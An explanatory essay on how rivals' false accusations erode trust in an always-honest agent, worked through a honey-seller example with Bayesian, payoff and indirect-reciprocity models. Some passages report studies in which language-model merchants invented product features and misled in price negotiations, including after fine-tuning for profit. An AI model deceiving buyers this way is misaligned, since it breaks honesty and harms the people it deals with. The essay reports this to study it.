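# False accusations by rivals and trust in an always-honest agent

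## What an always-honest agent relies on

An always-honest agent is a person, firm or AI system that never asserts what it believes is false, even when it would gain by it. The usual argument for this policy is that honesty earns a good reputation, which brings trade, help and partners. But a reputation consists of other people's beliefs, and third parties can lie to those people. A rival who profits from the agent's fall can falsely accuse it of lying, and people who can't check the accusation may treat it much as they would a proven one.

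Suppose a person or an AI system writes the listings for a honey seller on an online marketplace, and every jar labelled pure honey has held pure honey. A competitor then starts telling buyers that the seller cuts its honey with sugar syrup. Buyers cannot taste the difference, and some of them go elsewhere, although neither the honey nor the seller has changed.

### Why honesty can pay at all

The honest strategy is the policy of always being honest, judged by its gains over time against those of policies that sometimes lie. It starts with a loss, because the agent gives up whatever it could have gained by lying. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, measured something close to that loss in a simulated marketplace. They showed AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini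 2.5 Flash chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time, and even the least credulous buyer, Gemma 3 27B, chose it 80% of the time when only one feature was false. These are older models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The merchants were also language models, and under competitive pressure they had fabrication rates of 63 to 80% even when instructed to be honest.

Liars also do not necessarily suffer the harm their lies cause. *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper, describes the harm from deceptive product claims by AI systems tuned for sales as falling mostly on the public, and on the organisation behind the system only when a court finds it liable.

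Future sales can tip the balance toward honesty, because a buyer who got what the label promised comes back and may tell a friend. Game theorists treat reputation as a signal that a player has committed to a fixed strategy. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) describes a reputation as worth building when higher payoffs later offset the time and money it takes. In *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) distinguish direct benefits, such as a partner choosing the agent for the long term, from help given by people whom the agent never helped. The second kind is the basis of indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who are reported to have helped others. Whether these benefits make up for the gains the seller forgoes by not lying depends on how often lies are discovered and how long the seller stays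 in business. It also depends on buyers continuing to believe the seller, which a competitor's accusations may undermine.

### Honesty, reputation and trust

It helps to keep three things apart that everyday speech runs together. Honesty is a fact about the agent: what it asserts matches what it believes. Reputation is what others believe about its honesty, from their own experience or from reports. Trust is acting on that belief, as when a buyer pays for a jar without sending a sample to a laboratory. (Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, place trust slightly earlier, in the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects good behaviour. For the seller only the purchase brings in money.)

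Any of these can be present without the others. A cheat may have an excellent reputation. A buyer may think the honey seller is probably honest but still buy from someone else, because an equally good jar is one click away and a small doubt is enough to decide between them. A modest change in belief can therefore cause a large drop in trust.

A false accusation damages the seller's reputation, which reduces trust in the seller. Because the seller is already always honest, it cannot repair the damage by becoming more honest.

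The seller's vulnerability to a false accusation depends on where buyers get their beliefs about it. A customer of ten years can judge from the many jars they have opened, while a new one has only reports. Researchers call such reports gossip when they concern an absent third party, whether they are true or false. People rely on them heavily. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) had 309 Dutch adults log the gossip they sent and received over ten days, a total of 5,284 instances. Recipients rated their belief in what they heard at 6.37 on average, where 7 meant "definitely true". When a report made someone they knew look trustworthy, they were more inclined to help that person and less inclined to avoid them. The researchers could not tell which reports were true, and they recorded intentions rather than actions. Still, the study suggests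 that the competitor's story will have the most effect on people who have never bought from the seller, whom a business needs in order to grow.

### What makes an accusation false

Kennedy and Schweitzer define an accusation as an assertion that another party's behaviour or character has failed to meet a standard which that party was responsible for meeting. It has an accuser, a target and a negative claim, and it need not be true or even well founded. There is also an audience, the people who decide whether to believe it. A false accusation, or slander, is a report that the target lied or cheated, made by an accuser who knows the target did not. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) uses the computer science term "badmouthing" for one form of slander, in which a group of agents collude to give another agent abnormally low ratings.

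Some untrue complaints are honest mistakes. Real honey crystallises, so a buyer who opens a grainy jar may sincerely report that it is full of sugar. Such mistakes still harm honest sellers. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, a seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1. Each round it recovers a fraction ρ of its distance from 1, and under the simplest penalty it loses c times the complaint rate. An honest seller still receives mistaken complaints at some rate p. Recovery and loss balance where ρ(1 − r) = cp, so the seller's reputation settles at about r = 1 − cp/ρ, which is below 1. In the simulations, truthful merchants lost between 4 and 11% of their sales under five penalty rules. They lost nothing under the rule Yang and colleagues propose, which ignores complaints up to a threshold set a little above the normal rate of mistakes.

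A competitor who knowingly files false complaints is a different problem, because the competitor decides how many there will be. The study did not simulate this, but the proposed formula suggests what would happen. Above the threshold, the penalty per complaint rises with the seller's reputation, up to about 4.6 times its base level, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. A competitor who pushed the honey seller over the threshold would therefore trigger a heavier penalty the better the seller's reputation was. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) point out in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* that models treating false reports as noise usually take their rate as given, whereas lying is a strategy that becomes more common when it succeeds.

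Then there are statements by the seller that mislead without being lies. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over groceries and scored their honesty from 0 to 4:

| Score | Conduct |
|---|---|
| 0 | Outright lies |
| 1 | Misleading but technically true |
| 2 | Withholds damaging information without lying |
| 3 | Open, while still pursuing its own interest |
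| 4 | Fully helpful, even against its own interest |

When only one side knew both parties' price limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 across five models. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". AI systems are thus not always-honest sellers by default, and training can make them less honest, as it did when the researchers fine-tuned a small model to earn more from its bargains.

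Strictly, the definition of an always-honest agent excludes only the bottom score. A honey seller who prints "packed in the Alps" on imported honey has asserted nothing false. But a buyer who finds out will feel cheated, and a competitor who then calls the seller a liar can cite the label, even if the charge is technically wrong. The honey seller in the example also avoids misleading labels like this one. It could still be wrong in good faith, for instance if a supplier had diluted a barrel without telling it. The label would then be false without the seller having lied, but buyers with a laboratory report might not make that distinction.

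An exposed lie is a real lie that the audience learns of and has good evidence for. A false accusation can reach buyers in the same words, such as "there is syrup in that honey", even though the seller told no lie. Buyers who cannot examine the evidence have little besides their opinion of the accuser to tell the two apart.

### Why rivals have a motive

The competitor has a motive to drive buyers away from a rival honey seller when buyers are limited, because it can then compete for the sales its rival loses. If there were more buyers than all the honey sellers together could serve, the competitor would gain little by doing this.

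Wu and colleagues turn this into a small model. A gossiper's payoff is the receiver's payoff times the gossiper's stake in the receiver, plus the target's payoff times the gossiper's stake in the target:

E(gossiper) = V(receiver) × E(receiver) + V(target) × E(target)

The gossiper's stake V in another party is positive if the gossiper gains when that party does well, and negative if the gossiper loses. Suppose the seller (the target) is honest, and a purchase would leave the buyer (the receiver) better off by B and the seller by S. A truthful report lets the sale go ahead and a slander stops it, so slander benefits the gossiper whenever V(receiver) × B + V(target) × S is below zero. A competitor who is indifferent to the buyer and loses by the seller's success always meets that condition, but one who also sells the buyer bread, and wants her prosperous and content, may not. The model assumes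 that receivers believe whatever they hear and that liars are never punished, so it describes the motive to slander without the checks that could restrain it.

There is some evidence that people respond to these incentives. In *Competitive gossip*, Hess and Hagen (2021) asked 600 people online to imagine a cousin or colleague competing with them for something valuable, and to say how likely they were to pass on various statements about that person. In the office version, participants were more willing to repeat damaging statements, by 0.38 of a standard deviation, when the promotion came with a large pay rise instead of a small one. Having fewer promotions available had a similar effect, but it lost statistical significance when the researchers dropped their control variables. Participants read that the statements were true, so the experiment shows a willingness to repeat damaging statements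 rather than invent them. In a laboratory game described in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, players reported more negatively on rivals with all other measured factors held constant, which is closer to slander.

People do not always lie when they could gain from it. Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Nasty and Noble Notes*, set up a game in which an observer could profit by describing a cooperative player as uncooperative. Observers did this no more often than when they had nothing at stake, although they did lie more to make an uncooperative player look good when that paid. Observers who could profit from lying about a cooperative player shared the listener's winnings and were not competing with that player, so the finding may be better evidence about greed than about rivalry.

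The competitor may want to look trustworthy as well as take the seller's customers. In a study by Kennedy and Schweitzer, participants who read about a presenter rated their trust in him at 5.65 out of 7 when he called a colleague's business proposals unethical, and 5.26 when he kept quiet. That accusation was fair, since the colleague had suggested selling a hazardous glue in countries with weaker rules. The gain in trust also depended on observers thinking that the accuser meant to defend a moral norm, and it was at risk if the accusation turned out to be false. If nobody discovers the lie, a competitor who slanders the seller could still gain both the seller's customers and a reputation for honesty.

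### What the seller can and cannot say back

An honest seller accused of cutting its honey can deny the charge, but a seller who does cut its honey can deny it just as easily, so a denial alone gives buyers almost no evidence. Giardini and colleagues draw the underlying principle from signalling theory. A signal stays reliable when its costs or benefits differ between honest and dishonest senders, so that sending it is worthwhile only for the honest.

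The always-honest honey seller cannot use several replies that might help another seller. It cannot invent a counter-charge, though it can truthfully say that the accuser also sells honey and stands to gain, which helps if observers care about motive. It also cannot confess to something it did not do in order to be forgiven. Kennedy and Schweitzer cite a 1995 article by Bradford and Garrett arguing that a firm may reduce the harm to its image by admitting that it fell short and offering a concession. An unscrupulous firm can do this whether or not it is guilty, by blaming one bad batch, apologising and offering a refund. The honey seller can offer the refund but not the admission, and some buyers may take the refund as an admission anyway.

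The third restriction is that the seller cannot tell buyers what they already believe merely because they believe it. If buyers are convinced that everyone in the trade adds a little syrup, the easy reply is "we used to, and we have stopped". The honest seller has to contradict them, which may sound to them like another lie. It also cannot say that nobody has ever complained, since someone whose jar crystallised surely has.

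An always-honest agent has no real lies to find, however long an investigator spends opening jars and reading invoices. A seller who lies now and then risks being caught at every inspection, so inviting an inspection is much riskier for that seller than for an honest seller, and the invitation can provide information that a denial cannot. This advantage depends on the audience's ability to check. A laboratory can test today's honey, though the result does not prove what was in last year's. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, only the sellers have a record of what their products are, and the platform never sees the truth, so having nothing to hide helps much less there.

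The harm the competitor can do therefore depends on how much trust buyers lose when they hear a charge they cannot check, and how that compares with the trust they lose when a lie is exposed. If the two losses are similar, the seller has given up the profits of lying for years and still loses about as much trust as a liar who is caught. The harm also depends on what brings buyers back and whether the seller can afford to wait for them.

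## How accusations change trust and the payoff of honesty

How much an accusation should lower a buyer's trust depends on how often people accuse honest sellers compared with dishonest ones. A single accusation would prove a seller dishonest if nobody ever accused honest sellers, but it shouldn't change the buyer's trust at all if people accused both kinds equally often. For cases in between, the buyer can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

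### What a buyer should believe

Suppose a buyer is 95% confident that the honey seller is honest. Suppose also that over a season someone accuses 60% of the sellers who lie and 5% of the sellers who don't, the 5% coming from misunderstandings such as the crystallised jar. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.) Out of 1,000 such sellers, 950 are honest and 47.5 of those face an accusation. The other 50 are liars, and 30 of them face one. The chance that an accused seller is honest is therefore

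0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 47.5 / 77.5 ≈ 61%

The buyer starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the agent is honest, and each accusation multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth. Trust falls to 61% after one accusation, 12% after two and about 1% after three.

Trust should fall to 1% only if the accusations are independent, meaning that one accusation doesn't make another more likely among honest sellers or among liars. Three accusations count as only one if a competitor posted them all under different names, or if three customers are repeating a story they heard from the same person. In either case, trust should stay at 61%. Buyers rarely know whether the accusations they see are independent. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2018) studies this problem in workplace bullying and other abuses that seldom leave hard proof, including how the number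 of potential reports affects how much each one is worth as evidence.

Now suppose competitors start slandering, so that 40% of honest sellers face an accusation each season while the rate for liars stays at 60%. If buyers know this, each accusation lowers the odds that a seller is honest by only a third.

| What the buyer has heard | Trust if 5% of honest sellers are accused | Trust if 40% are accused and buyers know it |
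|---|---|---|
| No accusation this season | 98% | 97% |
| One accusation | 61% | 93% |
| Three independent accusations | 1% | 85% |

The honey seller is in danger if buyers don't notice that honest sellers are being accused more often. If buyers still think that only 5% of honest sellers face accusations when the true figure is 40%, their trust in two out of five honest sellers drops to 61% in a single season, and their trust in an honest seller who is accused three times falls about as low as it can go. Buyers can be credulous in this sense without being stupid, because the rate they are using was correct last year.

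Buyers who do know about the slander protect the honest seller, but they protect liars too. A liar with three accusations against it keeps 85% of their confidence. Averaged over a season in which a seller either faces one accusation or none, trust in the original market comes to 96% for an honest seller and 76% for a liar. With slander at 40% and buyers fully aware of it, the averages are 95% and 94%. The honest seller has kept its good name but has lost nearly all of its advantage over the liar, and that advantage was what it got in exchange for the profits it gave up. (Models of indirect reciprocity have a comparable threshold for how accurate reports must be before cooperation can last.)

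### Counting good and bad acts

Many buyers don't think about rates of accusation at all. They look at a record, such as a star rating, and count. A standard way to model this uses the Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is for the chance that the seller's next act will be honest. The buyer begins with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After h honest acts and l dishonest ones, the mean of the distribution is

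(h + 1) / (h + l + 2)

A seller without a record has a mean of 1/2. After 40 honest acts, the mean is 41/42, or 0.98. Ten accusations that the buyer believes add ten to l, just as ten exposed lies would, and lower the mean to 41/52, or 0.79. For a newcomer with only four honest acts, the same ten accusations lower the mean from 0.83 to 0.31.

So a competitor gets the most from each accusation by attacking early, before the other seller has built a record. The newcomer would need only 50 more honest sales to regain its old score, while the established seller would need 410 because its old score was much closer to perfect. But the established seller still has a score of 0.79 and can probably keep selling, whereas a newcomer at 0.31 may never find the 50 buyers.

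An accusation lowers trust less when the buyer only partly believes it. A buyer who thinks that one accusation in five is true might roughly count each one as a fifth of a lie, which would leave the established seller at 0.93 and the newcomer at 0.63.

The counting model fits an always-honest agent rather badly, though, because it treats honesty as a rate. Forty honest acts and one lie still give a high score of 0.95, but one real lie refutes the claim that an agent *never* lies. A buyer who chose a seller because it never lies, and who fully believes a single accusation, loses the reason for choosing it. Each accusation may therefore do more damage to an agent that advertises perfect honesty than to a seller known to be decent but fallible.

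### When honesty pays

These losses of trust can be turned into money. Let good standing earn the seller r per period more than it would earn without it. Let δ be the discount factor, the present value of one unit of income next period. In each period an honest seller loses its standing through a false accusation with probability q, the false-conviction rate, and for the moment lost standing never returns. The value V of having good standing is this period's income plus the discounted chance of still having the standing next period:

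V = r + δ(1 − q)V, so V = r / (1 − δ(1 − q))

A seller who lies once gains g. With probability d, the exposure rate, buyers find out and believe it. The liar is as open to slander as anyone else, so it keeps its standing with probability (1 − q)(1 − d), where an honest seller would keep it with probability 1 − q. Lying therefore costs an extra d(1 − q) chance of losing V, one period from now. Honesty pays if

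g ≤ δ · d · (1 − q) · V

With r = 5, δ = 0.95 and d = 0.5, the largest gain from one lie at which honesty still pays is as follows.

| False-conviction rate q | Value of good standing V | Largest gain at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 47.5 |
| 5% | 51.3 | 23.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 7.9 |

A false-conviction rate of only 5% halves the limit. In the formula, q appears only in the product δ(1 − q), so slander has the same effect as impatience. A seller with δ = 0.95 who faces a 5% rate has the same incentives as an unslandered seller with δ = 0.9025. Better detection of lies can't make up for this. Even if buyers caught every lie (d = 1), the limit at q = 5% would be 46.3, slightly less than with no slander and buyers catching only half of the lies.

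This inequality determines whether competitors who lie will earn more than an always-honest seller, though that seller doesn't use it to decide whether to lie. Suppose each lie gains the seller 10. At q = 5%, a seller who lies every period can expect to earn 27.3 in total, while an honest seller can expect 51.3. At q = 20%, the liar can expect 24.2 and the honest seller 20.8. The increase in false accusations makes lying more profitable than honesty, even though the gain per lie and the rate at which buyers discover lies haven't changed.

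The calculation holds q fixed, but a more successful seller is a better target for slander. If r doubled to 10 and nothing else changed, the limit at q = 5% would double to 46.3. If the seller's success also drew enough slander to raise q to 20%, the limit would fall to 15.8, lower than before r doubled.

#### If standing can be regained

Suppose now that a seller who has lost its standing regains it with probability m in each later period. This helps both slandered sellers and exposed liars. The decision to lie depends on how much more a seller is worth with standing than without it. This difference is r / (1 − δ(1 − q − m)), and it replaces V in the condition. With q = 5% and m = 10%, the value of an honest seller in good standing rises from 51.3 to 75.3. But the largest gain from lying at which honesty is more profitable drops from 23.1 to 11.7, because a liar who gets caught can also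 regain its standing.

The result reverses if only slandered sellers can recover. With the same 10% chance of recovery for them and none for exposed liars, the limit rises to 35.2. Both kinds of recovery make honest sellers richer, but lying becomes more tempting when exposed liars can recover too and less tempting when only slandered sellers can. Some prospect of recovery also gives an ordinary seller that has lost its standing a reputational reason to stop lying, whereas if the loss is permanent, it has no reputation left to protect.

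#### If slander is aimed at honest sellers

A competitor may prefer to slander the sellers who threaten it most, and those are often the honest ones with loyal customers. Let q now be the rate for honest sellers and k a lower rate for sellers who lie. Honesty pays if

g ≤ δ · [(1 − q) − (1 − k)(1 − d)] · V

At q = 20% and k = 0, with half of all lies exposed, the limit falls from 7.9 to 5.9. If buyers expose only a tenth of lies, the bracket turns negative, and the seller would do better lying even if the lie itself earned nothing, because looking like a threat to rivals is now riskier than cheating. This requires competitors to know who is honest, and they may well know this better than customers do.

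If buyers knew that honest sellers were accused more often than liars, an accusation should *raise* their trust. For example, if 70% of honest sellers and 60% of liars were accused, one accusation should raise a buyer's trust from 95% to just under 96%. But few buyers would probably reason this way when a seller is accused of adding syrup to honey.

### Why a bare denial carries little information

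After one accusation in the original market, the buyer's trust is at 61% and the seller denies everything. By Bayes' rule, the effect of the denial depends on how much more often honest sellers deny such charges than guilty ones do. If both always deny, trust stays at 61%. If honest sellers always deny but one guilty seller in ten confesses or keeps quiet, a denial raises trust to 64%. Silence would then be much worse for the seller, because only guilty sellers are silent.

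Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can inform when speaker and listener want the same outcome, but an accused seller wants the sale whether or not the jar contains syrup. A long record of honesty doesn't make the seller's denial informative either, because the accusation is about whether that record is real. Experiments can show how real listeners respond to denials.

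*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* describes a market in which a provider is penalized more for falsely denying a failure than for truthfully denying one. Before the client gives any feedback, the provider can admit that the service failed and refund the price, with no mark on its record. If it insists that the service was good, the client may complain, and the provider then loses future business. When clients are truthful, only a provider that failed to deliver is penalized for insisting. A client who complains out of malice removes this difference, because the provider is then penalized whether or not it did the work.

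Jurca and Faltings, who designed the market, also calculate how many false complaints an honest provider can withstand. If p is the price, α the chance that a real effort succeeds, c the cost of that effort, and ν the rate of false complaints, each costing the provider ε, its average profit per order is αp − c − νε. Honest work is profitable as long as ν stays below (αp − c)/ε, so a provider with a thinner margin can tolerate fewer false complaints. In their example, a pizza service charges 1, spends 0.8 on delivery and arrives on time 99% of the time. With a penalty of 2.5 per complaint, which they use in part of the example, the service stays profitable if fewer than 7.6% of orders draw false complaints.

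The provider in this market knows when the pizza was on time, so it can identify a client who complains falsely as malicious. From then on, it can put in no effort for that client and refund her. This defence, which the honey seller may lack, works only if the same clients keep coming back under the same names.

### Punishing the innocent and missing the guilty

The payoff condition has a close relative in the economics of crime, where the question is how mistakes by courts affect the decision to obey the law. The basic result goes back to a 1986 model by the economist Ivan Png, which Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, restate. A person can gain g by a crime that carries a fine f. The court fines an innocent person with probability e₁ and lets a guilty one off with probability e₂. Crime fails to pay when

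g < (1 − e₁ − e₂) · f

Convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting one more guilty person, because deterrence depends on the difference between what happens to the guilty and what happens to the innocent. This symmetry assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs. The model also treats the fine as a single payment.

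When reputation is at stake, a rise in false convictions weakens the incentive to be honest more than an equal rise in missed lies, even for a risk-neutral seller. In the honey market without slander, lowering the exposure rate from 50% to 45% reduces the largest gain at which honesty pays from 47.5 to 42.75. Raising the false-conviction rate from 0 to 5% instead reduces it to 23.1. This is because the risk of false conviction recurs every period and reduces all the future income that honesty was supposed to protect, whereas an undetected lie matters only in the period when the seller tells it.

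Rizzolli and Stanca mention a counterargument by Henrik Lando, who holds that convicting the wrong person for a crime that someone did commit doesn't weaken deterrence. If the risk of being blamed for someone else's crime is the same whether or not a person commits crimes of their own, it doesn't affect their decision to commit one. This reasoning doesn't apply to slander, even when it strikes honest and lying sellers alike, because a seller can lose its standing only once, and slander makes that standing less worth keeping. It would apply if the penalty were a fine that a court could levy twice.

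They also cite Isaac Ehrlich's observation that a wrongful conviction may deter crime if onlookers believe it was correct. Other honey sellers who believe the story about syrup might conclude that adulteration gets caught and stop doing it, but the story won't deter the competitor who invented it.

#### An experiment with theft

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each began with 10 euros and could take another 10 from a stranger. A thief who was caught paid a 10-euro fine but kept the stolen money, and a student who took nothing could be fined by mistake. The students knew the probability of each kind of fine. In the first study, 48 students made a series of these choices.

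| Court errors | Students who stole |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Half of the guilty escape | 81.3% |
| Half of the innocent are fined | 86.5% |
| A quarter of each | 77.1% |

In the second study, 144 other students each made a single decision. Of those who knew that half of the guilty would escape punishment, 75.0% stole, compared with 91.7% of those who knew that half of the innocent would be fined instead.

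Wrongful convictions thus did more harm, and the control conditions suggest that the reason was risk aversion rather than a special bitterness at being punished for nothing. These conditions changed the starting money so that theft offered the same gain in expected utility under both kinds of error, and the difference disappeared. An honest student who started with 10 euros risked going home with nothing, and for a risk-averse person the drop from 10 to 0 outweighs a rise from 10 to 20. By the same reasoning, a small honey business that one bad season could ruin has more to fear from slander than the average loss would suggest.

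The students faced very high error rates and had no reputation to lose, so the percentages don't carry over to a market. When half of the guilty escaped, a thief ended with either 10 or 20 euros and an honest student with exactly 10, so no student could end up worse off by stealing. A quarter of the students in the second study still refused to steal, compared with about one in twelve when half of the innocent were fined.

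#### Honest sellers who leave

Besides choosing between honesty and lying, the seller can close the business. Rizzolli and Stanca credit *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) with the point that legal errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities at all. This result depends on people being able to choose whether to take part. Suppose the honey seller could earn the equivalent of 30 in another trade. At q = 20%, honest selling is worth 20.8, so the seller leaves. A competitor who gains 15 from a lie in every period can expect 32.3, so it stays.

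If honest sellers leave first, a buyer's starting confidence of 95% that a seller is honest soon becomes too high. With a starting confidence of 80%, one accusation in the original market lowers the buyer's trust to 25%.

Demanding more proof before believing an accusation would keep more honest sellers in business but also let more liars go unpunished. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) studies how much proof to require in models where the prospect of mistaken sanctions discourages harmless acts as well as harmful ones. A buyer also sets a burden of proof when deciding how many complaints to ignore.

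### When honest work looks dishonest

In all of these models, the seller can keep behaving well while it waits for buyers to return. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case where the wish to look honest destroys the business. In the example, which *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out in detail, a mechanic sees whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, and the two are equally likely. Motorists come one after another, and each knows which repairs the mechanic did earlier but not which repairs the cars needed. An honest mechanic prefers to do the right repair, but there is a small chance that this one is a crook who replaces every engine.

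Suppose motorists initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is a crook, and a wrong repair costs them twice what a right one is worth. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is a crook, because a crook always replaces the engine and an honest mechanic does so half the time. Motorists stop coming when the probability reaches two thirds. It is 56% after seven replacements in a row and 72% after eight, so they leave after the eighth.

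An eighth car then arrives that does need a new engine. If the mechanic replaces the engine, he loses all future trade. A tune-up would be useless for this car, but it would prove he is honest, since the crook never does one. A mechanic who cares about future income will do the tune-up. The eighth motorist foresees this and stays away, so replacing the seventh engine already ends the mechanic's trade. The same reasoning then applies to the seventh motorist, the sixth, and so on back to the first. Ely and Välimäki prove that as the mechanic becomes more patient, the most he can earn shrinks towards zero.

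According to Ely and colleagues, the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that customers can stay away, and when they do, nobody learns anything new about the mechanic. The second is that anything he could do to attract them has some chance of looking like the work of a dishonest mechanic. Letting customers find out afterwards whether the repair worked solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate.

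An always-honest mechanic would replace the eighth engine and lose the customers. If motorists think such mechanics are common enough, they keep coming and the unravelling never starts, so the result fails. Ely and Välimäki show that it also fails when the customers have long-run interests of their own. A regular customer may put up with some doubt now to get good repairs later.

The mechanic's bad luck comes from the cars, but a competitor could cause similar bad luck through slander. Slander could also push less scrupulous sellers into the mechanic's kind of mistake. A honey seller tired of hearing that grainy honey is full of sugar could overheat every batch to keep it runny, which would reduce complaints but make the honey worse. *Doing Bad to Look Good*, which reports an experiment on such behaviour by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, found that people acted badly when a good image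 would earn them money in later rounds, but not merely to be well thought of.

### Does the truth come out in the end?

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) gives a more hopeful result for the honest seller. It shows that when others see only noisy public signals of what a player does, the player cannot forever keep up a false reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to continue once everyone knew its true motives. Roughly, one bad report hardly hurts a pretender with an excellent name, so it cheats a little. The bad reports pile up, and the audience eventually learns what kind of player it is.

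An agent that is always honest by nature isn't pretending, so the argument that imitators are eventually exposed doesn't apply to it. But the audience can only learn who is honest if liars get bad reports more often than honest agents do, and slander narrows that difference. Suppose a seller in the honey market lies persistently, and each season brings either one accusation or none. If 5% of honest sellers are accused each season, a well-informed buyer who starts out 95% confident that the liar is honest will typically need about five seasons of evidence to drop to 5%. If slander raises the accusation rate for honest sellers to 40%, the buyer will need about 73 seasons, which is far longer than a seller's career.

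### The cost of acting on every report

Acting on every accusation to catch liars sooner can backfire, even when the danger is too few true reports. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows this in a model where a principal, such as the head of a company, relies on a monitor to report a misbehaving agent. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal steps in. If the principal steps in exactly when the monitor reports, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported, so the threat works and the monitor keeps quiet. The threat is weaker if the principal sometimes acts without a report and sometimes ignores one, because the agent can no longer be sure that an intervention followed a report.

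The result depends mainly on the assumption that the agent can retaliate and can see when the principal has acted. This assumption fits a large honey company that can drop a small supplier for complaining well, but it fits complaints from an anonymous reviewer much less well.

The natural way to protect a slandered seller is to penalize accusations, but a penalty that falls on every accuser also silences the truthful ones. Jurca and Faltings put a small fine on any client whose complaint contradicts the provider, which in their example is a pizza delivery service. In the equilibria they consider most plausible, clients never complain, and the service can sometimes save money by delivering late. As many as a tenth of the reports on record may then be positive reports about late deliveries.

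## Simulated populations in which reports can be false

So far we have treated the rate of false accusations as fixed. In a simulated population it can change, because agents who do well become more common and agents who do badly die out. Few researchers have let it change. Giardini and colleagues note that almost all models and experiments on gossip assume the gossip is honest. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, dropped this assumption from a standard model, and cooperation collapsed in nearly every run.

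### How accurate reports must be

Their model builds on the donation game. Two agents are paired at random and will probably never meet again. One of them, the donor, can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The recipient gives nothing back, so the donor gains from helping only if other agents hear about it, label the donor good, and later help the donor because of that label.

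Let μ be the chance that a label is wrong. An agent who deserves a good label gets help when the next donor has the label right, which happens with probability 1 − μ. An agent who doesn't deserve one gets help only when the donor has it wrong, with probability μ. Behaving well therefore raises the chance of help by 1 − 2μ, and since help is worth b and behaving well costs c, it pays only if

1 − 2μ > c/b

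With b = 3 and c = 1, μ has to be below one third. At exactly one third, a generous agent gets help two times in three and a selfish one gets it one time in three. That difference of one third, multiplied by the benefit of 3, is 1, which only equals the cost.

| Benefit b (with c = 1) | Highest share of wrong labels at which helping pays |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |

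The limit stays below 50% however large the benefit, because at 50% a label is no better than a coin toss. For the honey seller, c corresponds to the profit it gives up by not lying, and b to the business that a good reputation brings.

The condition assumes that good and bad agents are equally likely to have the wrong label. If a share s of good agents have a bad label and a share f of bad agents have a good one, the advantage of being good is 1 − s − f, the same expression as in Png's model of court errors. Without false praise, slander would have to mislabel two thirds of the good agents before helping stopped being worthwhile at b = 3. This margin is less safe when listeners repeat what they hear and when the number of liars can grow.

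### What happens when lying can spread

Számadó and colleagues took their set-up from a 2009 model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak. Each of the 100 agents keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. A donor can help, refuse, or punish the recipient. Punishing lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and the recipient's by 4. Between games, a listener asks a randomly chosen speaker about a third agent and adopts the speaker's opinion without checking it. In the 2009 version, speakers made only occasional mistakes, and enough conversation got rid of them. Számadó and colleagues instead gave each agent one of four reporting strategies.

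| Reporting strategy | Report on a good agent | Report on a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Good | Bad |
| Always favourable | Good | Good |
| Always unfavourable | Bad | Bad |
| Inverted | Bad | Good |

At the start, 80% of the agents reported honestly, and 80% helped good recipients while refusing or punishing bad ones. The rest had strategies drawn at random. Both reporting and helping strategies could then evolve.

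The agents also needed a social norm, meaning a rule for labelling a donor after seeing what it did. The researchers tried four. Under all of them, a donor who helps a good recipient becomes good and one who turns on a good recipient becomes bad. They differ in how they label a donor who meets a *bad* recipient. (The alternative to helping was punishment under scoring and shunning, and refusal under the other two.)

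| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses or punishes a bad recipient | Runs out of 1,700 in which cooperation survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-standing | Good | Good | 96 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 89 |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | 2 |
| Stern-judging | Bad | Good | 0 |

The 1,700 runs for each norm consist of 100 runs at each of 17 values of b, from 1 to 5. A run counted as a collapse when the original cooperative strategy had died out and cooperation had fallen below 5%. Across the four norms, cooperation lasted the full 10,000 generations in fewer than 3% of runs. Starting with 90% honest reporters and 90% cooperators raised the number of runs in which cooperation lasted to only 107 under simple-standing and 105 under shunning, and did not change it under the other two norms. Harsher punishment raised the number under shunning to 120.

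Some of these runs could not have succeeded. At b = 1 the recipient of a gift gains no more than the giver gives up, and at b = 1.25 helping stops being worthwhile once a tenth of the labels are wrong. But stern-judging failed in every run, including those at b = 5, where the population could have tolerated 40% wrong labels.

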